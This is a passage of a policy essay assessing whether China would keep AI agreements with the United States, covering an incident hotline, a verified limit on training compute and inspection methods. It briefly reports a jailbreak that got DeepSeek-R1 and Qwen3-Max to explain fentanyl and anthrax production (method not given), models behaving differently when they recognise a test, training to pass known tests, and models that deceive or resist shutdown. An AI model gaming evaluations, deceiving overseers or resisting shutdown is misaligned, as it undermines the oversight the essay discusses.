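The Straits Times reported that Bessent expects the two governments to share testing methods and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China would lose little by taking part and might learn from the exchange.

The danger is that Beijing will suspend the exchange. It cut off military talks in 2022, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. But the exchange could also fail on the American side. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. American laboratories that believe the charge will not want to explain their tests to those accused, especially since a developer who knows a test can train a model to pass it.

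#### A verified limit on training

Suppose the treaty's limit is 100 units of computing power, and American companies already use 100 for their largest models while Chinese companies use 60. The treaty would immediately stop American companies from using more, but it would not restrict Chinese companies until they also reached 100. Several years of perfect compliance before then would be very weak evidence about whether China would comply afterward.

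Verification raises the forecast from 15 to 50 per cent partly because inspectors deter cheating, and partly because a government that planned to cheat would have good reason not to sign a treaty with intrusive inspections, as China refused unwanted subsidy terms in the first Trump trade deal. The same reluctance makes such a treaty unlikely. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, says Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others, at least on nuclear weapons.

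### Who would rely on China's word

Dodge and Hochberg think the record makes an AI arms control treaty unsafe. The forecast for an unverified limit supports them. Their argument is weaker against a limit with inspections, where the chance of cheating matters less than how long it would go unnoticed. If inspectors would find a forbidden training run within a month, the United States risks roughly a month's delay, but if they would take two years, a 50 per cent chance of compliance is far too low. The argument barely applies to the incident channel, since a warning line that China ignores leaves Washington about where it was before, provided nobody there was relying on it.

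Alex Colville of the China Media Project is sceptical for a different reason. Colville easily got two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max, to explain how to make fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. Colville concludes that when safety conflicts with national development, we should expect "China first, not safety first". This is evidence of weak safeguards and of provincial governments that put growth first, but Beijing had not promised another government that it would prevent such failures. Like the CFC-11 case, it is relevant to China's capacity to enforce a commitment. If Chinese regulators cannot make a company fix a well-known flaw, they might also struggle to make it report an accident.

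Others would rely only on what they can check. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, gives the clearest version of this view in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), arguing that governments are wrong to try to build trust first and cooperate afterwards. Dong concedes that an open safety pledge without outside verification offers Washington little reassurance, "however sincere it may be". But Beijing cannot trust tests that American institutions write for American products either. Dong wants independent testers to run repeatable tests before a model's release. After release, systems would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and cryptography would let a company prove such facts without revealing the model.

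Dong admits that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so checking has to be continuous. For a limit on training, a bigger gap is that these checks cover only declared models. A state that wanted to cheat would train a model in secret. Inspectors would have to find the data centre, perhaps from its electricity use or records of chip sales, but chips bought through middlemen would be missing from those records.

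Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Dong's, told Lim and Kok that the incident channel needs only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. After the balloon affair, however, Chen (2023) argued in *A Crisis in Communication* that hotlines need a foundation of trust and that governments should save them for true emergencies. The hotline record supports Chen on whether Beijing answers, but Sun may still be right that two governments can build the line, appoint contacts and agree on what counts as an incident without trusting each other.

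The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, sees real interest in AI governance in Beijing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements of that interest, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control" and a Chinese ambassador's remark that humanity must be able to press a stop button. Most were made in speeches to foreign audiences and did not require China to give anything up, and MIRI picked them because they were encouraging.

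The best item on its list is a September 2026 warning from the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The committee said AI was showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and discussed models that deceive people or resist being shut down. Officials who write standards for Chinese companies have less reason to try to impress foreigners, but they still have some. Colville found that an official commentary on an earlier Chinese framework described winning international trust as a way to help Chinese AI expand abroad.

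China's conduct would be better evidence than either. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to stop AI from escaping control. The controls would also keep valuable technology away from competitors, so they fit MIRI's reading and Colville's equally well.

### Is AI a core security interest?

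Critics can object that this sorting by features ignores that Beijing treats AI as vital to national security. On this view, AI commitments belong with those on the Spratlys and Hong Kong, and the right starting figure is 17 per cent or less.

The premise is largely true, and it applies to Washington too. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but consider AI so important to their competition that it is "very difficult to take aggressive action together" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

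China's compliance can vary between promises on the same subject, even when that subject is a core interest. Territory is one, yet some rules on the Indian border held better than others. The objection that AI is also a core interest is strong for a limit on training, which would stop Beijing from doing something it considers vital. The forecast for that commitment, 50 per cent, is therefore closer to the territorial figure than to the trade one. The objection is weaker for a promise to answer alerts about a runaway agent, because keeping it would not require Beijing to give up anything it considers vital.

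The critics reasonably reply that Beijing can decide during a crisis that even a phone call affects its security, as it did over the balloon. China may therefore come to treat a promise as a security matter even if it looked harmless at signing.

Concern for the regime's survival can also give Beijing a reason to comply. The Communist Party keeps people in charge of its nuclear weapons because its own survival depends on it. If its leaders came to believe that an AI system could escape their control, they would have the same reason to keep to a limit on training. Xi's speeches are consistent with that belief but don't establish that he holds it. Much stronger evidence would be Beijing holding back a leading Chinese company's model because it feared losing control of it, even while an American rival was ahead.
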